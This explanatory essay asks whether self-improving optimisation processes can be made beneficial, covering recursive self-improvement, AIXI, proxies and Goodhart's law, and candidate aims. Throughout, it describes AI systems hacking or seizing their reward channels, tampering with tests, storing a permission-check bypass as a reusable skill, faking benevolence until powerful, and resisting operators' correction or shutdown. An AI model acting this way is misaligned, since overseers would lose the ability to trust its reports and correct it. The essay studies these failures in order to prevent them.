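# Can self-improving optimisation processes be made beneficial to humanity?

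## What a self-improving optimisation process is and what would make one beneficial

An optimisation process is anything that searches among possibilities and keeps the ones that score higher on some measure. A self-improving one also changes how it searches, so that later searches are faster or cover more possibilities. Whether people can build one that benefits humanity is an open question. Writers on artificial intelligence have discussed it since the 1960s, though for most of that time nobody knew how to build such machines.

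### Optimisation and its measure

Natural selection is the oldest example. Random mutations produce variants of an organism, and the variants that leave more offspring become more common. The measure is reproductive success, and the process involves no planning. Training a neural network is a much faster search. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, and repeats. A planning agent searches over its own future actions. For instance, a chess program lists the legal moves, examines possible replies, scores the resulting positions, and plays the move that leads to the best one.

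One yardstick fits all of these. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, proposed to take every possible outcome, count those that rank at least as high as the outcome the process reached, and compare the two numbers:

> bits of optimisation = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

If only one in a thousand possible results is at least as good as the one a process reaches, the process has exerted about 10 bits of optimisation, or about 20 if only one in a million is. Yudkowsky gives the example of a Toyota Corolla. Almost none of the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms would make a vehicle of any sort, so the car is heavily optimised even though better cars are possible.

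Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can work out the exact figure for a car or an animal, but the formula is still useful because it leaves open how outcomes are ranked. "At least as good" means good by the process's own ranking, which can be any consistent one. A process can therefore exert enormous power in favour of outcomes that people would find worthless or terrible. Its ranking determines whether it does people good or harm, and its power limits how much it can do.

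The ranking also makes a strong process predictable. Someone playing against Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, could predict that it would win but not which moves it would make. So we need to know a strong process's aim, meaning what its choices actually push towards, which may differ from what its builders intended.

### Degrees of self-improvement

Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of self-improvement in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*. In local improvement, a system revises its answer within a single task and keeps nothing afterwards. In persistent adaptation, it carries a change into later work, perhaps as a stored note, a new tool or altered weights. In recursive development, it changes the procedures that generate, judge or accept later changes. Those procedures make up the improvement mechanism. A successor is the version of a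 system that results from an accepted change, whether someone edited the old system or trained a new one.

A hypothetical case from the same survey shows why it matters what a system retains. Two coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, find the same way to complete a task by bypassing a permission check. One agent gives its unsafe answer and retains nothing. The other stores the workaround as a reusable skill, earns a high score with it and uses it again in later work. A model that learns from the records of that work may learn the same shortcut. If the agent could also change the rule for what it stores, a bias towards shortcuts could shape every skill it acquired afterwards.

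Some definitions of *recursive* self-improvement are broader than others. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) includes any series of self-improvements in which later ones use the results of earlier ones, and treats a gain in the ability to improve as a special case. The special case is the one that matters for safety, because it can change how anyone checks the later steps. In this narrower sense, a system undergoes recursive self-improvement when it improves the means of making later improvements or of making its successors.

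How much of the work people still do is a separate question, and it causes a good deal of confusion. In October 2026, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer attended a meeting where a working group tried to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. Conitzer (2026) recounts in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that the group soon found it had no agreed meaning for the term. If the term covers cases where people still carry out some of the steps while AI speeds up the rest, recursive self-improvement has already begun. Gong and colleagues treat this as a matter of degree, which seems right, since autonomy and recursion can occur separately. Conitzer also asked a commercial AI system, in a single high-level prompt, to train as large a language model as it could and then improve the result. It did both with almost no help. But the new model was far weaker than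 the system that trained it, and that system had not changed, so the process was highly autonomous but involved no self-improvement.

### The cycle of improvement

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides one round of improvement into four stages. First, the system diagnoses a limitation in its behaviour or in how it learns. Second, it proposes changes that might remove the limitation. Third, it evaluates them against an acceptance rule, the condition a change must meet before the system adopts it. The rule should include a check that nothing else has got worse. Finally, the system installs the changes that passed, and the next round starts from the updated system.

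The cycle becomes recursive when the system applies the same four stages to the improvement mechanism. Pu and colleagues write this with three components. The policy *h* is whatever carries out the tasks, such as a model together with its instructions, memory and tools. The inductive bias *B* is the set of choices that govern how the policy learns, including which data it learns from and what objective it trains on. The update function *U* is the procedure that revises *B*. With *A* for the learning process, *E* for new experience, *F* for feedback and *t* for the number of rounds completed, one round looks like this:

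> hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁), run under the bias Bₜ
>
> (Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The second line is recursive because *U* appears on both sides. The current procedure for revising the learning choices also produces the procedure used for the next revision.

Suppose a coding agent keeps submitting patches without testing them. It could change only *h* by adding a standing instruction to run the tests first, trying the instruction on tasks it had not used before, and keeping it if results improve. It could instead change *B*, and with it the way later policies learn, by revising the rule that selects its training examples so that more of them show a missed test and its correction. It would judge the new rule by a trial training run. Or it could change *U* by coming up with such selection rules differently, replacing a simple adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate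 rules. The only way to judge a new *U* is to run trial rounds of improvement with it and compare the resulting policies.

By this standard, many self-modifying systems are not fully recursive. Promptbreeder, a 2023 system, evolves prompts for language models together with the prompts that mutate them, but the procedure that alters the mutation prompts stays fixed. Gong and colleagues use a looser definition, under which a new rule for choosing training data would arguably count. The exact definition matters less than the fact that, in all three versions of the coding example, Pu and colleagues fix the objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget from outside. If a mechanism can also rewrite its own acceptance rule, a rising score may mean only that the system has changed what it measures.

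### From Good's argument to the 2010 statement of the problem

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Good defined it as a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that retellings often omit.

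In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers later turned the argument into a mathematical induction. It starts with humans designing the first machine more intelligent than they are. If every machine that surpasses its designer by some ratio can design a successor that surpasses it by at least the same ratio, then enough generations will produce a machine far more intelligent than any person. At a steady gain of 10 per cent per generation, a hundredfold increase in intelligence takes 49 generations.

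Chalmers calls the supposition about ratios the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could be false. If a gain of 10 per cent led only to a gain of 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, the series would level off about 21 per cent above its starting point. Chalmers nevertheless finds the thesis plausible because fairly small differences in ability between human designers seem to make large differences in what they design. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle is that people, or the machines themselves, might not want to build the next machine.

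The Singularity Institute, a small non-profit in San Francisco that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studied what the machines would do with their ability, a question this reasoning leaves open. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes the institute's main goal as an AI with benevolent motivations that are "reliably stable under self-improvement", which it calls Friendly AI. The danger it describes is that a powerful system indifferent to people could use the energy and materials they need to live for some unrelated aim.

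They also suspected that building AI was mainly a software problem, which would take new insight to solve and not just Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. This has proved only partly right as a forecast about capability. New algorithms mattered, but so did scale, whose importance Conitzer now treats as settled. The suspicion looks stronger when applied to motivations, since faster hardware makes a search more thorough without changing its goal.

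In 2026 the problem became practical. The AI developer Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems, which was speeding up its work. It said that no system could yet develop its successor unaided, and that such a system was not inevitable but could arrive before most institutions were ready. Its competitor OpenAI has also published concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and several start-ups now exist to build self-improving AI.

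### What "beneficial" requires

Whether a process is beneficial depends on its effects. Chalmers distinguishes effects that are good for particular people from effects that are good from a neutral standpoint, and notes that the two can conflict. For example, someone might argue that replacing humanity with more intelligent minds would be good from a neutral standpoint, though it would plainly be bad for the people replaced. Benefit to humanity is the more ordinary standard, and replacing humanity would not meet it.

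A self-improving optimisation process will be beneficial only if it has a good aim, keeps it, and is competent enough to carry it out. Chalmers imagines a highly capable system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence; in the long run, people could not count on surviving alongside it. A system might also start with a good aim and lose it, for example if an emergency forced it to build a powerful successor with no time to get the successor's values right. And a system with a good and lasting aim could still do damage by mistake, such as by recommending a medicine whose side effects it had misjudged.

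Yudkowsky and colleagues gave priority to an agent's aim. They held that nobody can guarantee how an agent's dealings with the world will turn out, but that people may be able to guarantee what it is trying to do. For example, inspecting Deep Blue could not establish that it would beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, but might well reveal that it searched for winning positions rather than losing ones. They also argued that errors in the aim are harder to correct, because an agent can learn from a failed tactic and try another, whereas a bad change to its own code may remove its motivation to fix the error. This argument is persuasive where the agent can try again after a mistake in the outside world, but some mistakes allow no second attempt, so the agent's competence matters too.

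A system is *aligned* when it has the aim that its builders intended and that aim is good for people. The second condition is needed because builders can intend something harmful. The early literature repeatedly separates a system's power from its aim. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* treats building a mind and making sure that it benefits the world as two different questions. His later essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) suggests that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be a more accurate name than "artificial intelligence". The phrase is clumsy but useful, because the problem does not depend on whether a machine is conscious, resembles a person, or deserves to be called intelligent.

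### The problem as an induction

A proof by induction shows that every member of a series has some property. It needs a base case, which shows that the first member has the property, and a step, which shows that any member with the property passes it on to the next. Chalmers uses this pattern for capability, and remarks that the argument needs only some property that people can give to the first machine and each machine can give to its successor. The same pattern fits safety. If the first system is safe, and every safe system produces only safe successors, then every later system is safe, however capable it becomes.

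*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, divides the problem in much the same way. The base case requires that people can trust the AI they build with their goals, and the step requires that an agent can trust its future selves. In the hardest version of the step, an AI must build a successor that is more intelligent than itself but still trustworthy and helpful. This is difficult partly because the successor could be malicious, and partly because the AI may not fully understand its own goals and so may not know exactly what to pass on.

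For the induction to work, "sound" must include both a good aim and the ability and disposition to make only sound successors. A system with a good aim could still be careless in judging changes, and then the line would go wrong at the second generation. This demands a lot of the first system, though the line need not go on forever. Chalmers points out that an argument of this form can stop after a fixed number of generations, such as a hundred.

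Unlike the steps in a mathematical series, those in a real system are also uncertain. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought that a self-modifying AI might need to make a million consecutive code changes without a catastrophic one. If each change independently carried a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through them all would be about 37 per cent. A system can also change how its steps are judged, and Pu and colleagues warn that earlier checks may no longer hold when it revises its improvement mechanism. However, people can interrupt and repair a real process if they notice the fault in time and still have the means to act.

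Making such a process beneficial therefore comes down to a set of tasks that someone has to carry out, or has to judge that others have carried out:

1. State the aim. People cannot measure most of what they care about directly, so in practice this involves a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real thing.
2. Get a first system that has the aim. Together with a good statement of the aim, this supplies the base case.
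3. Vet each change before installing it. The acceptance rule might be a mathematical proof that the change is good, or a set of tests.
4. Keep the aim through many generations. Aim stability is the property that successors keep the aim of the system that made them, and small losses that pass unnoticed in one step can add up over a hundred.
5. Use AI for the safety research, at least in part, since people working alone may be unable to study each successor before the next one arrives.
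6. Keep people able to intervene. This is easier if the system is corrigible, meaning willing to let the people responsible for it correct it, change it or switch it off.
7. Decide whether to let the process run at all. That calls for an overall safety assessment, a judgement from all the evidence of how likely the next system is to be safe, and for someone with the authority to act on the answer.

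## Stating the aim, and why more computing power does not supply it

It is easy to say that a self-improving process should benefit people, but nobody has yet specified that aim in a form that a machine can act on and that remains correct when the machine searches far more thoroughly than its builders can. A thought experiment about a computer with nearly unlimited power shows why faster computers do not remove this difficulty.

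*MIRI's Approach* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a hypothetical computer the size of Jupiter, with access to the internet and to some robotic factories and laboratories. It has the very simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. Diamond here means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms, and for the sake of the exercise nobody minds what the machine takes apart to get the carbon. MIRI said that nobody knew what program the computer should run. The institute's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), had already used diamond as an easy substitute for vaguer human goals, such as flourishing.

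Asking how a computer could solve a problem with unlimited computing power separates a lack of speed from a lack of ideas. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by working through every possible line of play. No real computer could do that, and Deep Blue was still 46 years away, but from then on people knew what their chess programs were approximating. Nobody has written a comparable description of how a computer could pursue a beneficial aim, even with unlimited computing power.

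### AIXI, the best program for an unlimited computer

The nearest thing to such a paper concerns intelligence in general. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, an ideal reinforcement learner, which is an agent that learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, still treat it as the best-understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line:

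> aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

In each turn *k*, AIXI takes an action *aₖ*, and the environment returns an observation *oₖ*, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward *rₖ*. The last turn is *m*.

The rest is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI does not know what its environment is, so it considers every program *q* that might be producing what it sees. *U* is a universal computer, one that can run any program. The condition in the last sum keeps only the programs that fit the record so far, and each of these also predicts what will follow from future actions. A program ℓ(*q*) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), which halves with every extra bit, so simpler explanations count for more. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the last turn. The alternating sums and maxima to its left average over what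 the environment might return and assume the best action after each possibility, working back to the present as the search in a chess program does. "Arg max" then picks the action with the highest expected total.

Suppose that only two programs fit the record, one of 10 bits and one of 13, and that one turn remains. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives it a probability of 8/9 and the longer one 1/9. The shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer program predicts 0 for the left and 5 for the right. The expected reward is therefore 8/9 for pulling left and 5/9 for pulling right, so AIXI pulls left.

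Nobody can run AIXI's full calculation, which covers infinitely many programs. Hutter described AIXI as computable in the limit, meaning that a program given ever more time would eventually settle on AIXI's choices. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proved this false, but gave a version that is computable in the limit and comes within any chosen margin of the best expected reward. Genewein and colleagues explain that no agent collects more reward than AIXI, as defined, on average across all computable environments, weighted by simplicity, though another agent may do better in a particular environment.

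But human goals can enter the formula only through the reward, *r*. Once someone has fixed the possible actions and perceptions, the universal computer and the lifetime, everything AIXI does follows from the numbers it receives. It would maximise a reward that rose with human misery just as thoroughly as any other. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) adds that even a well-meant reward does not fully capture most human goals, because AIXI maximises a signal that reaches its senses, and those goals concern the world outside them.

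### Seizing the reward channel

A reward has to arrive by some physical route, such as a wire, a file or a person pressing a button. MIRI's essay explains that brute force could master any question-answering task if an indestructible box posed the questions and scored the answers. The box has to be indestructible because the search ranks plans only by their predicted score. If one of those plans is to open the box and fix its output at the maximum, the search will rank it first.

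Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), worked out when an AIXI-like agent would do this. They gave it a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its inputs before they reach it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to having such a box, and *r̄* the average reward it expects if it has one and leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least *p*, since a working box pays 1 every time. Leaving it alone is worth at most *p·r̄* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get perfect rewards in a world without a box. So the agent will use the box, at the latest, when

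> p > 1 / (2 − r̄)

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent cheats once it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If the average is 0.9, it cheats once it is about 91 per cent sure. A higher average reward for honest work therefore delays the cheating, but does not prevent it unless the reward is perfect.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent with a goal defined by its observations would also use the box, and so would one that tries to predict its inputs. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing from faked inputs, but that agent has no particular interest in people's welfare either.

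In 2012 Hutter nevertheless thought that AIXI would probably not hack its reward, because doing so, like taking drugs, would lead to an early death and so to little reward in the long run. Ring and Orseau had already considered this comparison and pointed out that the agent, unlike a human drug user, can still reason and receive information from outside. When they also let the environment alter the agent's code, they found that in a simplified case the agent's best policy matches that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The incentive to avoid death that Hutter relied on would lead it to protect itself and its false reward.

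Hutter later co-wrote a more pessimistic analysis, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), which considers people who send an agent a large reward when something in the world pleases them. The agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this, because the reward arrived every time they were pleased. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne conclude, subject to two assumptions, that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them too little to grow food.

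Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not intend. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes exploiting a badly written reward function from tampering with the process that delivers the reward. A cleaning robot rewarded for each item of rubbish it collects might empty the bin on the floor and start again. A better reward function would stop this, but no reward function, however well written, can stop a robot that is able to change the reward it receives.

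AIXI is idealised in unrealistic ways. It is incomputable, so it is not among the programs it considers and cannot model itself as part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, set out to prove which failures follow from this. Genewein and colleagues point to a newer version of the theory in which agents can reason about worlds that contain them. These changes improve the agent's model of the world but do not change where its aim comes from.

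### Rewarding the world instead of the signal

The obvious remedy is to rank plans by the state of the world they lead to. If the aim is to produce diamond, the machine would have to model the world, predict the outcome of each plan and measure how much diamond that outcome contains. AIXI's hypotheses do not allow this, because each one is an opaque program that outputs observations and rewards, and nobody knows how to find the carbon atoms in it.

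A readable model would not be enough either, because a machine that was good at science would change its model as it learned. It might begin with atoms, then discover protons and electrons, and later quantum fields. It would have to recognise diamond each time, though its first definition mentioned none of these later discoveries. Soares and Fallenstein call this problem ontology identification. An ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

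Some readers of MIRI's essay thought that its assumption of unlimited computing power was misleading. jacob_cannell suggested that vast computing power makes the problem look harder than it is, because it leads people to define values over an enormously complicated future. Children, in contrast, start with a small model of the world, and their values grow along with it. Another reader argued that real systems use several models at different levels of detail, and that any general AI would have to connect them anyway. MIRI replied that surplus computing power can always go unused, and that when nobody can solve a problem even in principle, a concept is usually missing.

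The readers' point about world-models has held up well, since neural networks have learned usable concepts of diamonds, people and promises from data without anyone first finding the brute-force solution. MIRI's point has held up better for aims, because no comparable method guarantees that a system's choices depend on those concepts rather than on a signal that usually accompanies them.

### Why most aims call for resources and self-protection

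An agent that ignored its reward channel and cared only about the world could still be dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the classic argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). More energy, materials, money and computing power will usually help a planning agent achieve its aim, whatever that aim is. It will also achieve more if it keeps running, becomes better at reasoning, and nobody changes its aim. Agents with quite different aims will therefore tend to take the same intermediate steps, even if they have no survival instinct or desire for power.

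Living things are a source of carbon for the diamond-maker. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that most goals would give a superintelligent agent reasons to take resources that people are using, and to deceive or resist operators who want to change it. Yudkowsky and colleagues add that such an agent might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, because being destroyed would end its work. If so, good behaviour by a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave. Similarly, Hutter expects an AIXI robot to improve itself because doing so helps to increase its reward.

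The main objection is that the argument applies only to agents that plan far ahead and always prefer more of something. A machine built to make one cup of tea within five minutes has little use for a power station. An agent whose rewards all fall within a short session in a sealed room gains nothing from what happens outside afterwards. The claim that *most* aims lead to these drives also depends on counting possible aims, but builders do not choose aims at random.

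The objection does show that the drives are not inevitable, but it is less reassuring about self-improving processes. People want these for long, open-ended work, such as curing diseases or designing better AI, and another computer would almost always help with that work. An agent with a good aim would also have Omohundro's drives, and in that case they might do no harm. Their main effect is to make a mistake in the aim more harmful and harder to undo, which is a reason to want a corrigible system.

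### The arithmetic of proxies

Builders are likely to get the aim wrong because they have to work with proxies for what they want. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

Suppose that every plan has a true value and that the proxy adds an error:

> proxy = value + error

Suppose a plan's proxy score is the sum of its value and an error, which are independent and each follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An optimiser examines *n* plans and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Because value and error have the same spread, each accounts on average for half of any given score, so the expected value of the chosen plan is half its proxy score, however many plans the optimiser examines.

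| Plans examined | Proxy score of the pick | True value of the pick | True value of the best plan | True value of the pick with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 0.000006 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 | almost 0 |

When the error is normally distributed, more search keeps helping, but slowly. Going from a hundred plans to a million less than doubles the true value. Anyone who looks only at the proxy will think the result is twice as good as it is, and the gap between the proxy and the true value widens as the search grows. At a hundred plans, halving the size of the error raises the expected true value from 1.8 to 2.2. Getting the same improvement from search alone would take about eight times as many plans.

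The last column replaces the normal error with one from the Cauchy distribution, which also has a single central peak but produces extreme values far more often. The largest error is typically in the tens among a hundred plans and in the hundreds of thousands among a million. True value varies by only a few units, so it has almost no influence on which plan is chosen. The expected true value of the chosen plan is then roughly 2π/*n*, so past a certain point searching more plans makes the result worse, until it is no better than picking a plan at random.

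Thomas Kwa and two colleagues proved a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They studied language models trained to score well with a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original. If the reward model's errors have light tails, as in a normal distribution, relaxing the penalty continues to make the trained model more useful. If the errors have heavy tails, the trained model can reach an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, even with the penalty in place. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is encouraging, but a much stronger search might find errors that theirs could not.

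Extreme errors do occur in practice. Soares and Fallenstein describe a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates natural selection, to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial and amplified a signal from a nearby computer instead of generating its own. It met the experiment's measure of success but would have been useless in another room. Tests on a simulated board would have missed the problem unless someone had thought to simulate radio waves.

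Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. A decade at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. If all of that increase went into searching more plans, it would take an optimiser from the table's top row to its bottom row. Whether people gained from this would depend on the tails of the error.

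### Candidate aims

Soares and Fallenstein imagine a superintelligent system whose job is to cure cancer. It steals resources, covers the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects. Its makers wanted it to cure cancer *without doing anything bad*, and that condition covers most of what people value. The main proposals for an aim are different ways to specify that condition.

One proposal is to extrapolate human wishes. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggest telling an AI to do what people would ask for if they knew everything it knows, thought as fast as it does and had considered many more moral arguments. They liken this to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for the state in which someone has adjusted their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. The approach is attractive because it leaves room for moral progress. They point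 out that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery, and that most random changes to its values would be even worse.

Nobody has specified the procedure. The outcome may depend on which facts a person learns first and which arguments they hear, and different people's wishes may never converge. The answer would also be nearly impossible to check. If the machine's answer was that wiser people would want something that now seems appalling, nobody could tell whether this was a moral discovery or a fault in the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein considered these problems largely philosophical, and they remain so.

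Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, favours machines that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from how people behave. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is. Suppose an assistant could book a trip that would be worth either +3 or −2 to its user, with equal probability. Booking it straight away is worth 0.5 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first, the user will agree only when the trip is worth +3, so asking is worth 1.5 on average. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to ask, and to let people stop it.

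This works only if the machine interprets behaviour correctly. Someone who loses every game of chess may be a poor player trying to win or an excellent one trying to lose, and an observer cannot tell which from the moves alone. A machine with the wrong theory of human error can become confident of the wrong preferences, and as it becomes more certain, it has less reason to ask. Soares and Fallenstein also warn that an agent of this kind would still have an incentive to resist changes to its rules for learning values, even if those rules were faulty. Training examples can also mislead it. After training on many scenes of happy people labelled "good", it might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build simple smiling puppets.

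A written constitution is more direct. Anthropic, for instance, trains its Claude models on a document that describes how they should behave and gives reasons. People can read, debate and amend it, which is a large practical advantage over an extrapolation that nobody can inspect. The weakness of a constitution is that it needs interpreting, because principles conflict and situations arise that no drafter foresaw. Countries have courts to settle what their constitutions mean, but an AI in the middle of a task has to settle it alone. A successor with different concepts may also read the same words differently. A text that nobody can amend also has the 1800 problem.

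The simplest candidate is for the system to obey its operators. This requires no theory of the good, and operators who notice a mistake can give a new order. But an order is a proxy for what the operator wants, as the cancer example shows, and a system that gains from satisfied operators can also gain by influencing what they ask for. The chief objection is political, since perfect obedience would make the system exactly as good as whoever controls it. Soares and Fallenstein warn that this could give a few people unprecedented power. They think designers have to consider the common interest as well as the operators' wishes.

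Any statement of the aim must specify whose good counts. It could be that of the operators, all living people, future generations or animals that can suffer. Soares and Fallenstein would include sentient animals and any sentient machines. Even among living people, preferences are hard to combine. Suppose one third of people rank three futures A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so whichever future is chosen, a majority would prefer a different one. Measuring how strongly people feel could resolve this, but only with a common scale for comparing different people's feelings, and choosing that scale is a moral decision.

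A combination seems more promising than any of these alone: a written text for ordinary conduct, questions to people where the text is unclear, limits on whose orders count, and a fair way to amend the whole arrangement. A major advantage is that people can correct it when it goes wrong, but it is therefore only as reliable as their ability to notice errors and act on them.

### Large models already understand human values

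Soares and Fallenstein compared learning values to recognising cats. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats in photographs, but a program can learn to do it from examples. Large language models have made a lot of progress in learning values this way. When asked whether a machine that cures cancer may kidnap test subjects, a model will answer no, give sensible reasons and handle stranger cases too. Some people conclude that stating the aim is no longer a problem, since builders can just tell the system to do what it has learned people would want.

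That removes a real part of the difficulty. Nobody needs to define flourishing in terms of atoms, or list every bad thing a medical researcher must not do. Ordinary English is enough for most purposes, and a model can point out ambiguities before it acts. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein thought it implausible that anyone could write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for simple tasks. This is much less of a concern now.

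They also wrote that a system clever enough to work out the intended goal would not necessarily pursue it. People who learn that natural selection made sex pleasurable for the sake of reproduction do not give up contraception. AIXI is a starker example. If its rewards came from a human teacher, it would have to understand the teacher's wishes very well to predict the rewards, but it would still rank its plans by reward alone. Its understanding would help it manipulate the teacher as much as please them. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model on text can be viewed as a limited approximation of AIXI's predictor, to which planning could then be added. Even if the predictor understood human values, the system's aim would depend on how it ranked its plans.

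Builders could have the model judge each plan and use its verdict as the score, but that verdict would be another proxy. A model learns about values from what people have written, mostly about ordinary situations. A powerful search looks for the highest-scoring plan, which may be unlike anything people have ever discussed. The model is most likely to be badly wrong about such plans, so a better average score on moral questions is little evidence that it would judge them well. Whether training can give a system the aim, as well as knowledge of it, is a separate question.

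### What would show that the task is done

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). Whether the aim is stated correctly is a question of validity, so a proof that the code meets its specification cannot settle it.

A solution to the diamond problem would be a good start. Researchers could put a program in a small simulated world, make it discover the physics for itself, and give it a way to fake its sensor readings. The program would pass if it made real diamond and kept making it after its theory of matter changed.

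Human aims need a different test, because nobody has a formula for the right answer. Researchers could choose tasks whose results can be checked later, such as treatment plans that doctors can follow up, and let a system search ten, a thousand and then a million times as hard for plans that the stated aim ranks highly. People who had not seen the scores would judge the results. If their judgements levelled off or fell while the scores kept rising, the stated aim would have failed, and the point where this began would show how much search it could reliably guide. People who disagree deeply about morality would also have to accept how the aim treats their disagreements and how they could revise it. No candidate has yet passed such a test with as much search as a self-improving process could carry out.

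## Getting a first system that has the intended aim

Even with a perfect statement of the aim, builders would still have to make a system that pursues it. This first system is the base case in the induction from one safe system to the next, and a mistake here does more harm than most. The system will propose changes to itself, help to judge them, and perhaps write the data that trains its successor. If its aim is slightly wrong, every successor that keeps the aim will keep the error too, so aim stability is worth having only when the first aim is right. A capable system would even have a reason to preserve the error because, by Omohundro's argument, a successor that shares its aim is one of the best means of achieving that aim.

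### Training scores behaviour, whatever the aim behind it

Developers give a neural network an aim only indirectly, by adjusting its weights until its outputs score well. The score depends only on the outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two well-known cases where this went wrong. An agent in a video game was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of the signs of disease. Both looked competent on data similar to their training data.

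More training need not help, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a training method makes each kind of attempt more or less common in proportion to its score, and 5 per cent of a coding model's attempts initially cheat by tampering with the tests. If cheating always scores 1 and honest attempts average 0.5, the odds of cheating double every round. Cheating then makes up 63 per cent of attempts after five rounds and 98 per cent after ten.

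A flawless grader would stop that, but it would not favour a disposition to do the job well over a disposition to do whatever the grader rewards. Both would lead to the same work and earn the same score on every task, so their shares would stay the same even after a million rounds.

Højmark and colleagues call the second disposition reward-seeking. Their definition covers systems that want approval for its own sake and systems that want it as a way to protect some other aim from modification. Real training is messier than the example, and Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Where the pressures are equal, though, the outcome depends on what the network had already learned.

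### Three places to intervene

Developers first pretrain a large language model to predict enormous amounts of text. They can then shape its behaviour by rewarding it, giving it examples to imitate, or examining its internals.

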